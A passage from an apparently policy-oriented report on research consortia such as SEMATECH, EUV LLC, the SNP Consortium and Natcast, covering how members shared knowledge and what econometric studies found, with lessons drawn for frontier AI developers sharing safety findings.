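The plan soon ran into trouble. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of chip technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on the production lines but made little progress. It found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, and its charter barred it from making chips for sale.

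The members also did not want to show one another how they made their chips. Making a chip took more than a hundred steps, and engineers had often mastered them by experiment, without a full scientific explanation. A company that mastered the steps better had an advantage its rivals could not easily copy. Ham and colleagues give the members' reluctance to share this knowledge as the main reason SEMATECH changed direction.

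SEMATECH's focus "zigged and zagged" in the first few years, according to Flamm and Wang. It cut its planned workforce from 750 to 650 to free money for research, and dropped a plan to build new clean rooms for each generation of chips. Noyce decided to leave the central factory only partly finished in 1989 and to spend more at suppliers and government laboratories. Benzmiller dates the main change to February of that year, when SEMATECH shifted its focus from its members' manufacturing methods to the companies that made their equipment. DARPA was uneasy about giving up longer-term research, but it had no vote to stop the change.

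Rivals found the new agenda easier to accept because it let them cooperate as customers. If two chip makers use the same etching machine, both gain when it breaks down less often. Neither has to reveal the recipe it runs on the machine, so they can still compete on recipes.

The chip makers had also been paying separately to help the same suppliers. Ham and colleagues describe one American chip maker's failed project with a supplier to modify a machine. The chip maker estimated that it paid about 20 percent of the $15 million cost and provided nearly 40 percent of the more than 14,000 hours of engineering. Many of the suppliers were small firms with a single product. SEMATECH taught them quality control, told them what chip makers would need next, and worked with them to calculate what a machine would cost over its whole life, including the purchase price.

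SEMATECH no longer needed a complete production line for much of this work, because its engineers could test one machine and simulate the rest of the line on computers. According to a history of SEMATECH that CSIS cites, this gave equally accurate results 25 percent faster.

After the change, secrecy became a problem for the suppliers, who competed with one another and feared that their designs would leak in a shared building. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the rights to the results. It also had to choose which firms to back. It invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, which closed anyway. Critics blamed the failure on SEMATECH's determination to save American companies in a business that had become global.

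For AI developers, the equivalent would be joint work on things they all buy, such as chips, data-centre equipment or testing software. They might well agree to that but refuse joint frontier development, which would require them to share their training methods.

Spencer took over in 1990, and SEMATECH reorganised again. In 1991 it drew up a master list of 58 results to deliver, with more attention to what all the members wanted. It then adopted a new long-range plan, SEMATECH II, in December 1991 according to Benzmiller, or in 1992 according to Flamm and Wang. The plan aimed to shorten the time between generations of chip technology, use more simulation in designing processes and equipment, and make factory machines and software work better together.

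### After the subsidy

The federal government had planned to pay for SEMATECH for five years and continued for four more. By the end, in fiscal 1996, it had contributed roughly $850 million, and the members slightly more. Moore said the industry itself decided not to ask for another extension, which surprised people in Washington. Ham and colleagues add that the industry had recovered and that Congress had become more sceptical of helping particular sectors, so another request might have failed.

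SEMATECH's budget then fell only modestly, from about $180 million a year in 1995 and 1996 to $160 million in 1997 and 1998. All of the $160 million was private, although foreign companies in a new international project paid some of it.

Most accounts end Japan's VLSI Project in 1980 because the joint laboratory closed when the subsidy ended that year. Ham and colleagues count the project as lasting until 1986, with companies paying about $40 million a year. The companies had paid almost the same amount while the government was covering 40 percent of a $70 million budget, so they did not make up for the lost subsidy. At SEMATECH, private money replaced most of the lost subsidy. MCC, which had little public money to lose, declined as its members left.

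The end of federal money also changed who could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it had turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States. Admitting NEC would have been awkward while taxpayers were funding SEMATECH to help American firms catch up with Japanese ones. By 1995 SEMATECH needed either more members or a smaller programme, and it eventually added members and shrank the programme.

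Chip makers wanted to increase the diameter of their wafers from 200 to 300 millimetres, which would fit about 2.6 times as many chips of the same size on each wafer. Developing the new equipment looked likely to cost more than $10 billion. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size, and people at both companies told Ham and colleagues that the cost of going first had outweighed the benefit. In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative, or I300I, with 13 chip makers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan.

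Some politicians worried that foreigners would now get knowledge that American taxpayers had paid for, so SEMATECH required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the federally funded work. Five foreign firms, none of them Japanese, joined the broader International SEMATECH in 1998. Ham and colleagues think Japanese membership may have been politically impossible even then.

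Ten Japanese chip makers formed a consortium, Selete, in 1996 to work on the same change of wafer size. Selete and I300I offer a better comparison of central and scattered research than the VLSI Project, because they had the same task at the same time. Selete spent about $56 million a year and tested machines mainly in a central laboratory on a Hitachi site, with temporary barriers between competing suppliers' machines. Selete's engineers also helped improve the machines. I300I spent about $24 million a year, did much of its testing at suppliers' sites, and left the suppliers to develop the machines.

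Then demand for chips slumped and engineers found ways to get more out of the old wafers, so the industry no longer needed the new equipment so soon. Selete's members had to keep paying for a large laboratory with little work. I300I's members had lost much less, but some of their suppliers had spent $25 million or more on each new machine and could expect few sales before 2002. The suppliers that had worked hardest to meet the consortium's timetable were worse off than those that had ignored it.

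Ham and colleagues take this as a general warning that when a whole industry agrees on one plan, its companies all risk making the same mistake, even though they can share the cost of getting it right.

### Natcast

The United States recently tried to build a public-private chip consortium on a much larger scale. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for chip research, much of it meant for a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC). By law, the NSTC must operate as a consortium with companies and several government agencies. Supporters often cited SEMATECH as the precedent.

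SEMATECH's founders, however, had created a consortium before asking the government for money, whereas this time the government had the money first and needed a consortium. A new non-profit company, Natcast, took on running the center. The Department of Commerce now says that its own former officials picked the committee that chose Natcast's founders, and that the trustees adopted bylaws those officials had recommended. The department said this to justify canceling Natcast's funding, so its choice of facts is hardly neutral.

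Outside advisers wanted the center to depend less on its members than SEMATECH had. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged it to take on long-term problems that no single company had a reason to solve. The paper recommended building the facilities around one main campus, so that the center's leaders could resist capture by industry. It also proposed moving from public money to members' fees over about ten years, on the model of imec, a Belgian chip research center. Imec began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 received 75 percent of its budget from industry, according to Zhang's *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (2025).

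Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members. It also planned three research facilities, including one in Albany, New York, where members could work with extreme ultraviolet lithography. The government was to provide almost all of its funding, up to $7.4 billion. The people who oversaw Natcast disagreed about whether the government had enough control over it. Five of them spoke to Zhang anonymously. One said that officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations had wanted more control, while a former board member thought that the department had too much, since it could veto any programme.

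The Biden administration signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. The agreement omitted the usual clause that lets the government end a contract at will, but in August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, declared the whole agreement void. He relied on a Justice Department opinion that Commerce had broken a law against setting up a corporation to act for an agency without specific permission from Congress. The Justice Department acknowledged in the opinion that it had earlier suggested, informally, that the plan was legal.

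In early September Natcast (2025) told its members that it was still discussing next steps with the Commerce Department. It stopped operating that month and laid off its staff, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The three facilities lost their federal funding. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

The center still exists in name. Under a charter of April 2026, the Commerce Department is to run it directly. The same month NIST, the department's standards agency, launched an investment fund for the center, which can invest in a company without requiring a particular research project. The law firm DLA Piper, in *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026), thinks officials have more discretion and are placing more emphasis on commercial products. The charter lists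 the Defense and Energy departments and the National Science Foundation as members, but officials told GAO in May that they had not yet engaged with any of them. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements and put the delay at two years or more. Commerce agreed in August to produce a plan.

Meanwhile the department has been giving CHIPS research money to individual companies, often in return for shares. Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, reports on five such awards in September. In November the department awarded up to $38 million to another quantum-computing firm, Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). These awards may produce good technology, but they make the government an investor in separate firms rather than a funder of research that rivals share.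 Fewer companies may also volunteer for a later consortium. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years working with Natcast only to see it disappear, and that many would now decide not to engage.

### Design choices that separate the cases

| | VLSI Project | MCC | SEMATECH | Natcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main push to start | Ministry and state telephone company | Companies | Companies, then Congress | Commerce Department |
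| Control of research | Companies and ministry | Members, programme by programme | Members | Natcast, with a government veto |
| Researchers | Company staff, some in a joint laboratory | Mostly hired from outside | Own staff and borrowed engineers | Facilities never opened |
| Public share of funding | About 40 percent | Very little | Half | Nearly all |
| After public money ended | Companies paid on at their old level | Does not apply | Private money replaced most of it | Closed within weeks |

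Natcast's quick end makes SEMATECH's arrangement look wise. Companies that pay half the cost from the start have a stake to protect, and a consortium they founded themselves is harder for a new administration to declare illegal. But SEMATECH had nine years to prove its worth before the federal money stopped, while Natcast had less than two. If DARPA had carried out its threat in 1988, when SEMATECH had no chief executive and its production lines were disappointing, SEMATECH might have closed just as fast.

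MCC is even harder to compare with SEMATECH. It hired its researchers instead of borrowing them, sold its programmes separately, took little public money and worked on more distant technology. Any of these differences could explain why less of its work reached members' products, and three consortia are too few to show which ones mattered. The cases also aren't independent, because SEMATECH's founders designed it with the VLSI Project in mind.

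The change inside SEMATECH is somewhat better evidence. When it shifted its focus from shared processes to suppliers' equipment, it kept the same members, a similar budget and the same system of borrowed engineers. Ham and colleagues report that cooperation among the chip makers became simpler. But SEMATECH had also just gained its first full-time leader, which may also have helped.

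## What members share and what they hold back

The company that told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet" was acting sensibly, because a member of a consortium gains most if its own people hear everything and say nothing. But if all fourteen members of SEMATECH had given that order and their engineers had obeyed it, the engineers would have learned nothing from one another.

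Engineers at SEMATECH began talking to one another for several reasons. They discovered that their employers had many secrets and problems in common. Gordon Moore, in the National Research Council's record, attributed some of the earlier silence to antitrust law. Chip makers had worried about legal trouble if they talked outside certain conferences, and new legislation let them discuss matters related to SEMATECH. Moore said companies then repeated less of one another's work and pursued fewer dead ends in their own laboratories. SEMATECH also turned to suppliers' machines, so engineers could help the group without revealing their employers' secrets.

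Moore and the others who tell this story led or supported SEMATECH, and they give no measure of how freely engineers talked before and after. The records of what SEMATECH sent its members and what it could not send are firmer evidence.

### How knowledge reached the members

SEMATECH relied mainly on people to take technology back to its members. It aimed to fill half of its technical jobs with engineers on loan from member companies. By September 1989, 181 of them held 51 percent of the posts in its operating divisions, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). SEMATECH wanted engineers with five to ten years' experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field. Each company sent between 3 and 27, roughly in line with its dues, so companies that paid more could also take back more technology. SEMATECH hired permanent staff for legal and finance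 jobs, where people would have little technology to take back.

Companies feared losing good engineers if they lent them to SEMATECH. The consortium promised not to hire anyone on loan without the employer's consent, but this did not stop rivals from making offers. In the Institute of Medicine's account, William Spencer warned that companies tended to lose returning engineers if they gave them no promotion, bonus or recognition.

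In GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), five of the seven member-company executives interviewed said personal contact through the borrowed engineers was the best channel for transferring technology. One preferred workshops and seminars, and one preferred written reports. The preference for personal contact makes sense because engineers had learned the craft largely by experiment.

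Documents worked well for sharing some kinds of knowledge, such as how to build a factory. SEMATECH built its test factory in 32 weeks, when a similar one usually took about two years, and then gave every member the blueprints, specifications and schedules. More than 200 people from the member companies and the Defense Department attended a three-day workshop on the factory, and SEMATECH followed it with an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions. Six members planned to copy the design in new or improved factories, and all fourteen expected to use parts of it. No member had to reveal a secret, because the factory belonged to SEMATECH.

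AT&T lent SEMATECH a process for making a type of memory chip, along with staff from two of its plants and some half-finished wafers. SEMATECH completed its first chips with this process in March 1989, three days ahead of schedule. But AT&T regarded the process as its own property, so SEMATECH could not pass the detailed steps to the other thirteen members. Its engineers could have kept raising the share of working chips, but SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that the other members would gain nothing from this. For the next generation, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to design new test chips, on the understanding that every member would receive the process data.

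Chip makers did share processes in other settings. By the mid-2000s, AMD, Samsung, Sony, Toshiba and others were sending engineers to IBM's site in New York to develop new manufacturing technology together and share the results (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). IBM ran that arrangement and chose its partners, which is quite different from asking fourteen rivals to open their processes to one another.

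A company can benefit from the knowledge built into a better machine without seeing the research behind it. SEMATECH aimed to pay 30 percent of the cost of developing new equipment and 10 percent of the cost of improving existing equipment, and suppliers were to pay the rest. In its most expensive project, it bought 14 lithography machines from GCA and put them in four members' factories to learn how they performed under different conditions. An executive whose company already used nearly all the machines in the improvement programme told GAO that the company had adopted virtually every improvement.

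This channel also needed some openness. Suppliers wanted technical data on how their machines performed in real production, but chip makers often would not share it. Of 31 supplier executives interviewed for GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), 21 complained about this. In June 1990 SEMATECH's members agreed to share more of this data, and their own plans, with their main suppliers. Two years later, 23 of 26 supplier executives said relations had improved, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). They were judging relations in general, so their answers do not show how much more data they received.

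### The roadmap

A new generation of chips needs many new machines and materials at once. A lithography machine that can print finer lines is of little use without a suitable light-sensitive coating to print on. No supplier wants to finish years before the others, but chip makers don't want to publish the product plans that would help suppliers prepare.

The chip industry responded with a technology roadmap, a shared forecast of what manufacturing would require and when. For each coming generation of chips, it listed requirements such as how fine the lines must be and how accurately one layer must line up with the next. It also marked the problems that could hold up everything else, which Flamm calls "showstoppers". Later international editions coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it in a factory.

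Engineers from the chip makers and their suppliers write the roadmap together. Suppliers can read in it what their customers will need several years ahead, and start research long before anyone places an order. Suppliers and university researchers can also see from a red entry where a solution would be valuable. By helping to write the roadmap, chip makers reveal roughly what they expect to need. But it states only what a machine must achieve, not the recipe a company will run on the machine or the design of the chips it will make. Members also have a reason to be honest, because a chip maker that misled its suppliers about its needs might find that nobody had built the right machine.

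The roadmap began as an American project. A government advisory committee convened a workshop on future manufacturing needs in the early 1990s, SEMATECH led the work that followed, and the industry issued national roadmaps in 1994 and 1997. By then many of the best suppliers were abroad, and a purely American forecast left out companies whose machines American factories needed. Industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then sponsored an international version, which SEMATECH and its Japanese counterpart Selete helped coordinate. Flamm, who had worked on the policy as a Defense Department official, knew of no other high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated new manufacturing methods in such detail. In 2016, a successor run by the engineering society IEEE replaced the international roadmap.

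The roadmap called for new generations every two years instead of every three, and the industry moved to the faster pace but found slowing down much harder. New generations were so expensive that companies repeatedly proposed going back to three years, and successive roadmaps scheduled the slower pace for later in the decade. When Flamm wrote, companies had mostly not slowed down. He explains that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if everyone else does too, and may lose a great deal if they don't. A published forecast was enough to help firms meet a date they all wanted to meet, but it gave them no way to hold each other back.

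### Members first

SEMATECH's general counsel explained its patent rules in *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator* (Dunn, 1997). The inventor's employer generally owned the patent, even if the inventor was on loan to SEMATECH. The owner could license the patent to others but could not stop fellow members from using it royalty-free. Outsiders needed the board's approval to license patents that SEMATECH itself owned, and none had licensed any by January 1997.

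These rules gave a company a reason to send inventive people, since it would own their patents. They also protected the other members, whose engineers might have contributed to an invention they could not patent themselves. SEMATECH held about 70 patents by then, many on simple improvements to existing processes. One covered a machine that polishes wafers with a pad whose pressure rises and falls to let polishing fluid flow in between strokes.

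SEMATECH's members gained the most, though not equally. In 1990 IBM was making chips with features 0.8 microns wide, while Rockwell's were 1.8 microns, so a technique for making the finest features was of little immediate use to Rockwell. Executives at ten American chip makers that had not joined told GAO that their companies had benefited slightly at most, although five of them thought SEMATECH was helping the US industry at least moderately.

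SEMATECH could not take back what a departing member's engineers had learned, so it could only delay or discourage leaving. The founding members promised to pay in full for the first four years, and a company that left lost early access to later results. This did not always keep companies from leaving. Samsung and LG left SEMATECH's project on larger wafers in 1997, even though they might lose early access to new lithography technology, as the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest noted. Samsung later became a full member of SEMATECH.

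SEMATECH eventually sold different levels of access. In 2004 it moved some of its work on factory methods into a separate body, which companies such as TSMC and NEC could join without seeing SEMATECH's most advanced research, including lithography.

### Rights for those who paid

EUV LLC, the Intel-led venture, needed extreme ultraviolet lithography, an invention that no chip maker had. Researchers at three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, had worked on it with public money. When that money ran short, Intel and its partners paid the laboratories to continue.

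They did so through a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract between federal laboratories and companies. The government may pay the laboratory's expenses but may not give money to the company. NSF's *Strategic Research Partnerships* explains that the company can receive the rights to inventions from the joint work, while the government keeps a nonexclusive licence. The laboratories had a similar rule for firms that only wanted to use their special equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* says that a firm that kept its work private paid the cost and generally got the patent rights, while a firm that published paid nothing.

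EUV LLC's members wanted to buy lithography machines rather than make them, so they needed to license the technology to a manufacturer. By the late 1990s the strongest makers were Nikon and Canon of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. Many people in Washington objected to sharing the results of American government research with Japanese firms, and Nikon and Canon stayed outside. ASML got in by promising to do research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy parts there. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, an American firm that also had access to the technology. The programme, carried out in American laboratories and paid for mostly by American companies, helped ASML gain a monopoly in EUV lithography.

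The laboratories' prototype showed that the method could print circuits, but it was far too slow for a factory. ASML and its suppliers spent billions of dollars and well over another decade developing the light source, mirrors and other parts before chip makers used the machines for mass production.

The funders had largely lost their advantage by the time chipmakers began using EUV machines for volume production, around 2019. Samsung and TSMC, which had not belonged to EUV LLC, were the first to do so. Of the funders, Intel followed only in 2023, and AMD had sold its factories years earlier. Exclusive rights helped persuade companies to fund risky research but could not ensure that those companies would be the first to use it.

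Members had little opportunity to defect during the work. The researchers and the prototype were in the national laboratories, so a company that left could not take them. The venture also controlled the rights, so the company could not easily build the machine alone or hire another manufacturer to build it. Because the laboratories were neutral ground, no partner had to reveal a manufacturing process.

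### Release to everyone

The SNP Consortium's drug-company members and the Wellcome Trust paid academic laboratories to find places where people's DNA differs by a single letter. The laboratories worked with DNA from 24 anonymous donors, so no company had to hand over its patients' records. The consortium put the results in a public database, where members saw them at the same time as everyone else.

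The consortium also filed patent applications, although it wanted no patents. The applications recorded the date of each discovery, so that nobody else could later claim to have made it first. Once the consortium published a DNA difference, other companies could no longer patent that difference as new.

The consortium opened the data to everyone, so every researcher who could use the map gained, including those at drug companies that had paid nothing. Companies that had hoped to sell access to such data or charge others for using it lost out.

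Members had little to gain by defecting. They could not get the data early, and they had no reason to leave with data that anyone could download. A company could have refused to pay and waited for the results, but the fee was small for a large drug company. Members could also profit from the map by comparing it with their own patients' responses to drugs, and they kept those results private.

Free release worked here because the members wanted to use the map, not sell it. AT&T could not have released its manufacturing process freely, since rivals would have used it to make competing chips.

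### A test for findings that rivals can share

Chip makers could discuss a machine's faults and help set the roadmap's targets without revealing their recipes or designs. Drug companies could publish the DNA map without revealing their patients' records. But the other members could use AT&T's process only by learning the steps that AT&T wanted to protect.

These cases suggest that companies have much less reason to hold back a finding if a rival can use it without learning the secret it came from. This applies only to commercial secrets, and such a finding may still be dangerous to publish.

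Developers can usually share **a dangerous-capability warning** with rivals. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The developer can tell rivals which step to check and how, and they can test their own models without knowing how it trained the new one. The warning does reveal something about an unreleased model's capabilities. An intermediary could reduce that disclosure by removing the company's name, much as SEMATECH did with its members' performance figures. The developers would still have to keep the details from people who might use them to cause harm.

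Whether a developer can share a safety technique may depend on how closely the technique is tied to its own model. A filter that checks questions and answers for weapons instructions can work with almost any model, so a developer can share it much as a supplier sells an improved machine. A method for training a model to refuse such requests may depend on the developer's own data and the order of its training steps. Rivals could learn the general idea from a paper, but the developer might have to reveal much more for them to get the same result. A technique may also become commercially valuable after publication, as the 2017 work on learning from people's judgements did.

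Developers have little reason to share a training method that makes models more capable with a whole industry, because the method is itself the secret. A licence would give its owner little protection, since a rival can use the method inside its own data centre and the finished model may show no clear sign of it. Dunn reports that SEMATECH considered how easily it could detect someone else using an invention when it decided whether to patent it. Developers might still share methods with one or two chosen partners, as IBM did with chip processes.

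Model weights are especially risky for rivals to share, because a company that receives them can use the whole model without the skill needed to make it. If that company leaves the partnership, the others cannot be sure that it has deleted every copy.

A developer can let partners use a model without giving them the weights, by running it on its own computers and sending back the answers. That is enough for many safety tests, though a partner could also use the answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. Companies that jointly owned a model could likewise let a single operator hold the weights, if they all trusted the operator.

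## What the measured results show

Sharing research with rivals is risky, so it is worth doing only if the members get something they could not have got alone. Clark McFadden told the National Research Council's symposium that SEMATECH had met its technology goals, but its members might have met them without it. Economists have had to estimate what American chip makers would have done in the 1990s without SEMATECH, usually by comparing members with firms that did not join.

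### Research spending at SEMATECH's members

Irwin and Klenow collected the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American firms whose main business was semiconductors. Only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members were among them: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other eight, including IBM and AT&T, were missing because semiconductors were not their main business.

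Before 1988, the six members spent an average of 10.5 percent of their sales on research, and the other firms spent 7.4 percent. From 1988 on, the members spent 11.4 percent and the others 11.3 percent. The other firms' much larger increase could be partly due to new entrants, which often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, adjusting for its age and for industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership lowered a firm's research spending, including its SEMATECH dues, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, they put the saving at about $300 million in 1991, or 9 percent of what the firms in their sample would otherwise have spent.

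The "commitment" hypothesis predicted that members' total spending would rise by up to 1 percent of sales, while the "sharing" hypothesis predicted that it would fall. Spending fell, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured sharing. They added that the government has no reason to subsidise sharing, since firms that save money by sharing already have enough reason to do it.

The estimated saving is surprisingly large. Split among six firms, $300 million is $50 million each, net of dues of up to $15 million. Each firm would have had to cut as much as $65 million of its own research because of a consortium that spent $233 million that year, which is nearly 30 cents per firm for every dollar SEMATECH spent. That is conceivable for machine tests that every firm needed, but it is a lot to expect from a consortium that had only recently changed direction. Irwin and Klenow also asked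 all fourteen members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference, and two said it had let them spend less.

Another reason for doubt is that research can fall as a share of sales because sales rise. The members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms, several times more than savings on research could explain, so something else was evidently helping them. The market was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors, which Intel and AMD made. If these two firms' sales grew faster than their research budgets, the share would have dropped without anyone cutting research. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Irwin and Klenow got similar results when they left out Intel and when they measured research against assets. Their estimates for investment and productivity were too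 imprecise to show anything.

### Flamm and Wang's reply

Flamm and Wang objected to both the conclusion and the numbers. They pointed out that lower spending does not necessarily mean less useful research. If fourteen firms each run the same $1 million test, and SEMATECH then runs it once for all of them, the industry spends $13 million less and gets the same result. Firms that save money this way also earn higher profits, which may attract new companies with their own research budgets.

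Lower spending also does not show why the members joined. In the two-firm model, rivals that commit to joint budgets also cut their research when little of it leaks to the other firm. Sharing can raise spending if shared and internal research are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. This was the case for the two firms that could afford a product only by splitting the preliminary work.

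Flamm and Wang also rejected the argument about subsidies. They cited the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that even an inventor with a perfect patent may earn less than the invention is worth to society, because the inventor usually can't charge each user the full value. Some research may therefore deserve public money even if other firms can't copy the results.

A rerun of Irwin and Klenow's original analysis turned up mistakes in their published tables. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets, and had printed one estimate a hundred times too large. After correction, SEMATECH's effect was a fall of 1.53 percentage points when large firms counted for more, but practically zero when every firm counted equally.

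The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members made a broad range of chips. Of the other 65 firms, 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors, 10 designed chips without making them, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang tried narrower groups, then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The table gives their estimates of how membership changed research spending, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. If an estimate is smaller than about twice its standard error, the true effect could easily be zero.

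| Firms compared | Data to | Large firms count for more | All firms count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms | 1993 | −1.5 (0.5) | 0.0 (0.6) |
| Broad-range chip makers | 1993 | −1.3 (1.1) | −0.2 (0.9) |
| Broad-range and specialised chip makers | 1993 | −1.5 (0.5) | −0.7 (0.7) |
| Broad-range chip makers | 1998 | −2.3 (0.9) | +1.2 (0.7) |
| Broad-range and specialised chip makers | 1998 | −2.3 (0.7) | −4.0 (5.0) |
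| The same, plus firms that only design chips | 1998 | −3.7 (1.4) | −6.5 (8.5) |

The estimates that give large firms more weight all point to lower spending. The others range from a small rise to a large fall, and none is clearly different from zero. Adding more data often made the estimates less precise, perhaps because SEMATECH's effect changed from year to year. Flamm and Wang also tried a method that corrects for a bias in the other methods. In the longer data, it gave falls of about 1 point, but these were too uncertain to rule out zero.

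All these figures measure the effect within a year. Firms adjust their research budgets gradually, so the long-run effect should be larger, and for broad-range chip makers it was estimated at 8.7 percent of sales. The members in the original sample were spending only about 11 percent, which implies that they would have spent nearly 20 percent without SEMATECH. That is hard to believe, and Flamm and Wang themselves concluded that this kind of model was missing something important.

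Equipment makers that had joined SEMATECH's sister organisation for suppliers may have increased their research, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. This matters because by 1991 more than half of SEMATECH's budget was going to projects with equipment makers. If suppliers took over work that chip makers had been doing themselves, some of the chip makers' apparent saving was a transfer from one industry to another.

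SEMATECH probably lowered its members' research spending somewhat, but nobody knows by how much or whether this was good or bad. Flamm and Wang were certain only that many members valued the consortium, because they kept paying for it after the subsidy ended. This is good evidence that those members benefited, but it doesn't show that the public got its money's worth.

### Who gained from SEMATECH

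Studying projects instead of companies avoids the need to find comparable outsiders. In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, Link, Teece and Finan (1996) calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of projects SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This measures members' gains more directly, but completed projects are likely to look better than a consortium's work as a whole, since some projects never produce anything usable. SEMATECH also favoured quick results, putting about 80 percent of its research money into projects meant to deliver within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a review of how industries have organised joint research. Link and colleagues did not try to estimate the return to society or determine whether members changed their own research budgets.

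Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (1997), noted a "conspicuous absence" of detailed case studies of what consortium members get back. Irwin and Klenow report one of the few company figures. Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. But Intel was a leading supporter of SEMATECH, and a company can't easily separate what it learned there from what its own engineers would have worked out.

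In his 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan measured how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, gained strongly. Members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD, gained little. He also found some evidence that non-members gained.

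Competition could explain this pattern. When several chip makers cut their costs at once, competition lowers prices, and much of the benefit goes to their customers. A company that puts its chips into its own computers keeps that benefit. If this explanation is right, Irwin and Klenow's sample left out the members that gained most. But share prices reflect only what investors expect. Good news about chip technology may also have raised expectations for the whole industry, lifting non-members' shares even if they learned nothing from SEMATECH.

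### Which Japanese consortia raised patenting

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) uses data on many consortia to examine which kinds work best, which a study of one consortium can't show. Usable data were available for about 145, from a nearly complete list of those the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, after the VLSI Project's joint laboratory had closed. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patent. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the members' patents in those categories before, during and after the joint work, and compared the counts with those of similar firms that had not taken part.

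Members and outsiders both patented more after a consortium began. This could mean that the results reached outsiders, or only that the government picked fields that were already growing. Members increased their patenting more than outsiders did, but the huge raw difference probably overstates the effect of joint research. Members were already about 60 percent ahead in the year a consortium started, too early for the research to explain much of that lead. In the strictest test, which compared each firm with its own record in the same field, the gain was about 5 percent in the Japanese firms' US patents. Firms usually sought US patents only for their more promising ideas, so these patents measure useful research better than Japanese ones do.

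The members' lead also shrank as consortia neared their end, from about 74 percent in the fifth year to 14 percent in the eighth, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect free riding. Until about 1990, the government often required the consortium, rather than its members, to own any patents from the joint work. A company that made a useful discovery near the end could wait until the consortium closed and then patent it in its own name. The firms may also have needed time to build on what they had learned, but the pattern suggests members paid attention to who would own the results.

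Consortia did better when their members already worked on similar technology. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this similarity by comparing the companies' patent portfolios, scoring each pair from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same mix of fields. A consortium whose members were closer than average by 0.21, a typical difference, had roughly 14 percent more US patents per member. They also counted how often members competed with each other, using market-share data for 591 kinds of product. A typical increase in this competition was associated with about 8 percent fewer patents, but the effect disappeared in some other tests.

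Consortia that did more basic research, as rated by the companies' own research managers, produced more patents. Whether they worked in a central laboratory or at the members' own sites made no clear difference, though this had been one of the main differences between the Japanese and American chip consortia. Budget also seemed to matter little. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more, but they had to assume that members split spending equally, and such rough figures could hide a real effect of spending.

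Frontier AI developers use similar methods but sell competing products. The Japanese evidence suggests that their similar methods should help joint research, while competition between their products may hurt it. They would do better to collaborate on early-stage research than on a finished model. However, the consortia studied were in other industries and usually brought together firms that were not direct rivals, so they offer little evidence about collaboration between direct rivals, the case that matters most for AI.

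In an earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), the same two economists found that frequent participants in consortia raised their research spending and got more out of it. Irwin and Klenow had found lower spending among SEMATECH's members. Both findings could be true, because joint research may replace a firm's own work in some consortia and encourage more of it in others.

### American ventures that did not pay

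The United States also subsidised many small research ventures between companies through the Advanced Technology Program, which paid half the cost of each project and in return required the companies to answer detailed surveys. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) uses a 2004 survey of 142 of these ventures, which started between 1991 and 2001. On average, each had between five and six partners and a budget of nearly $12 million.

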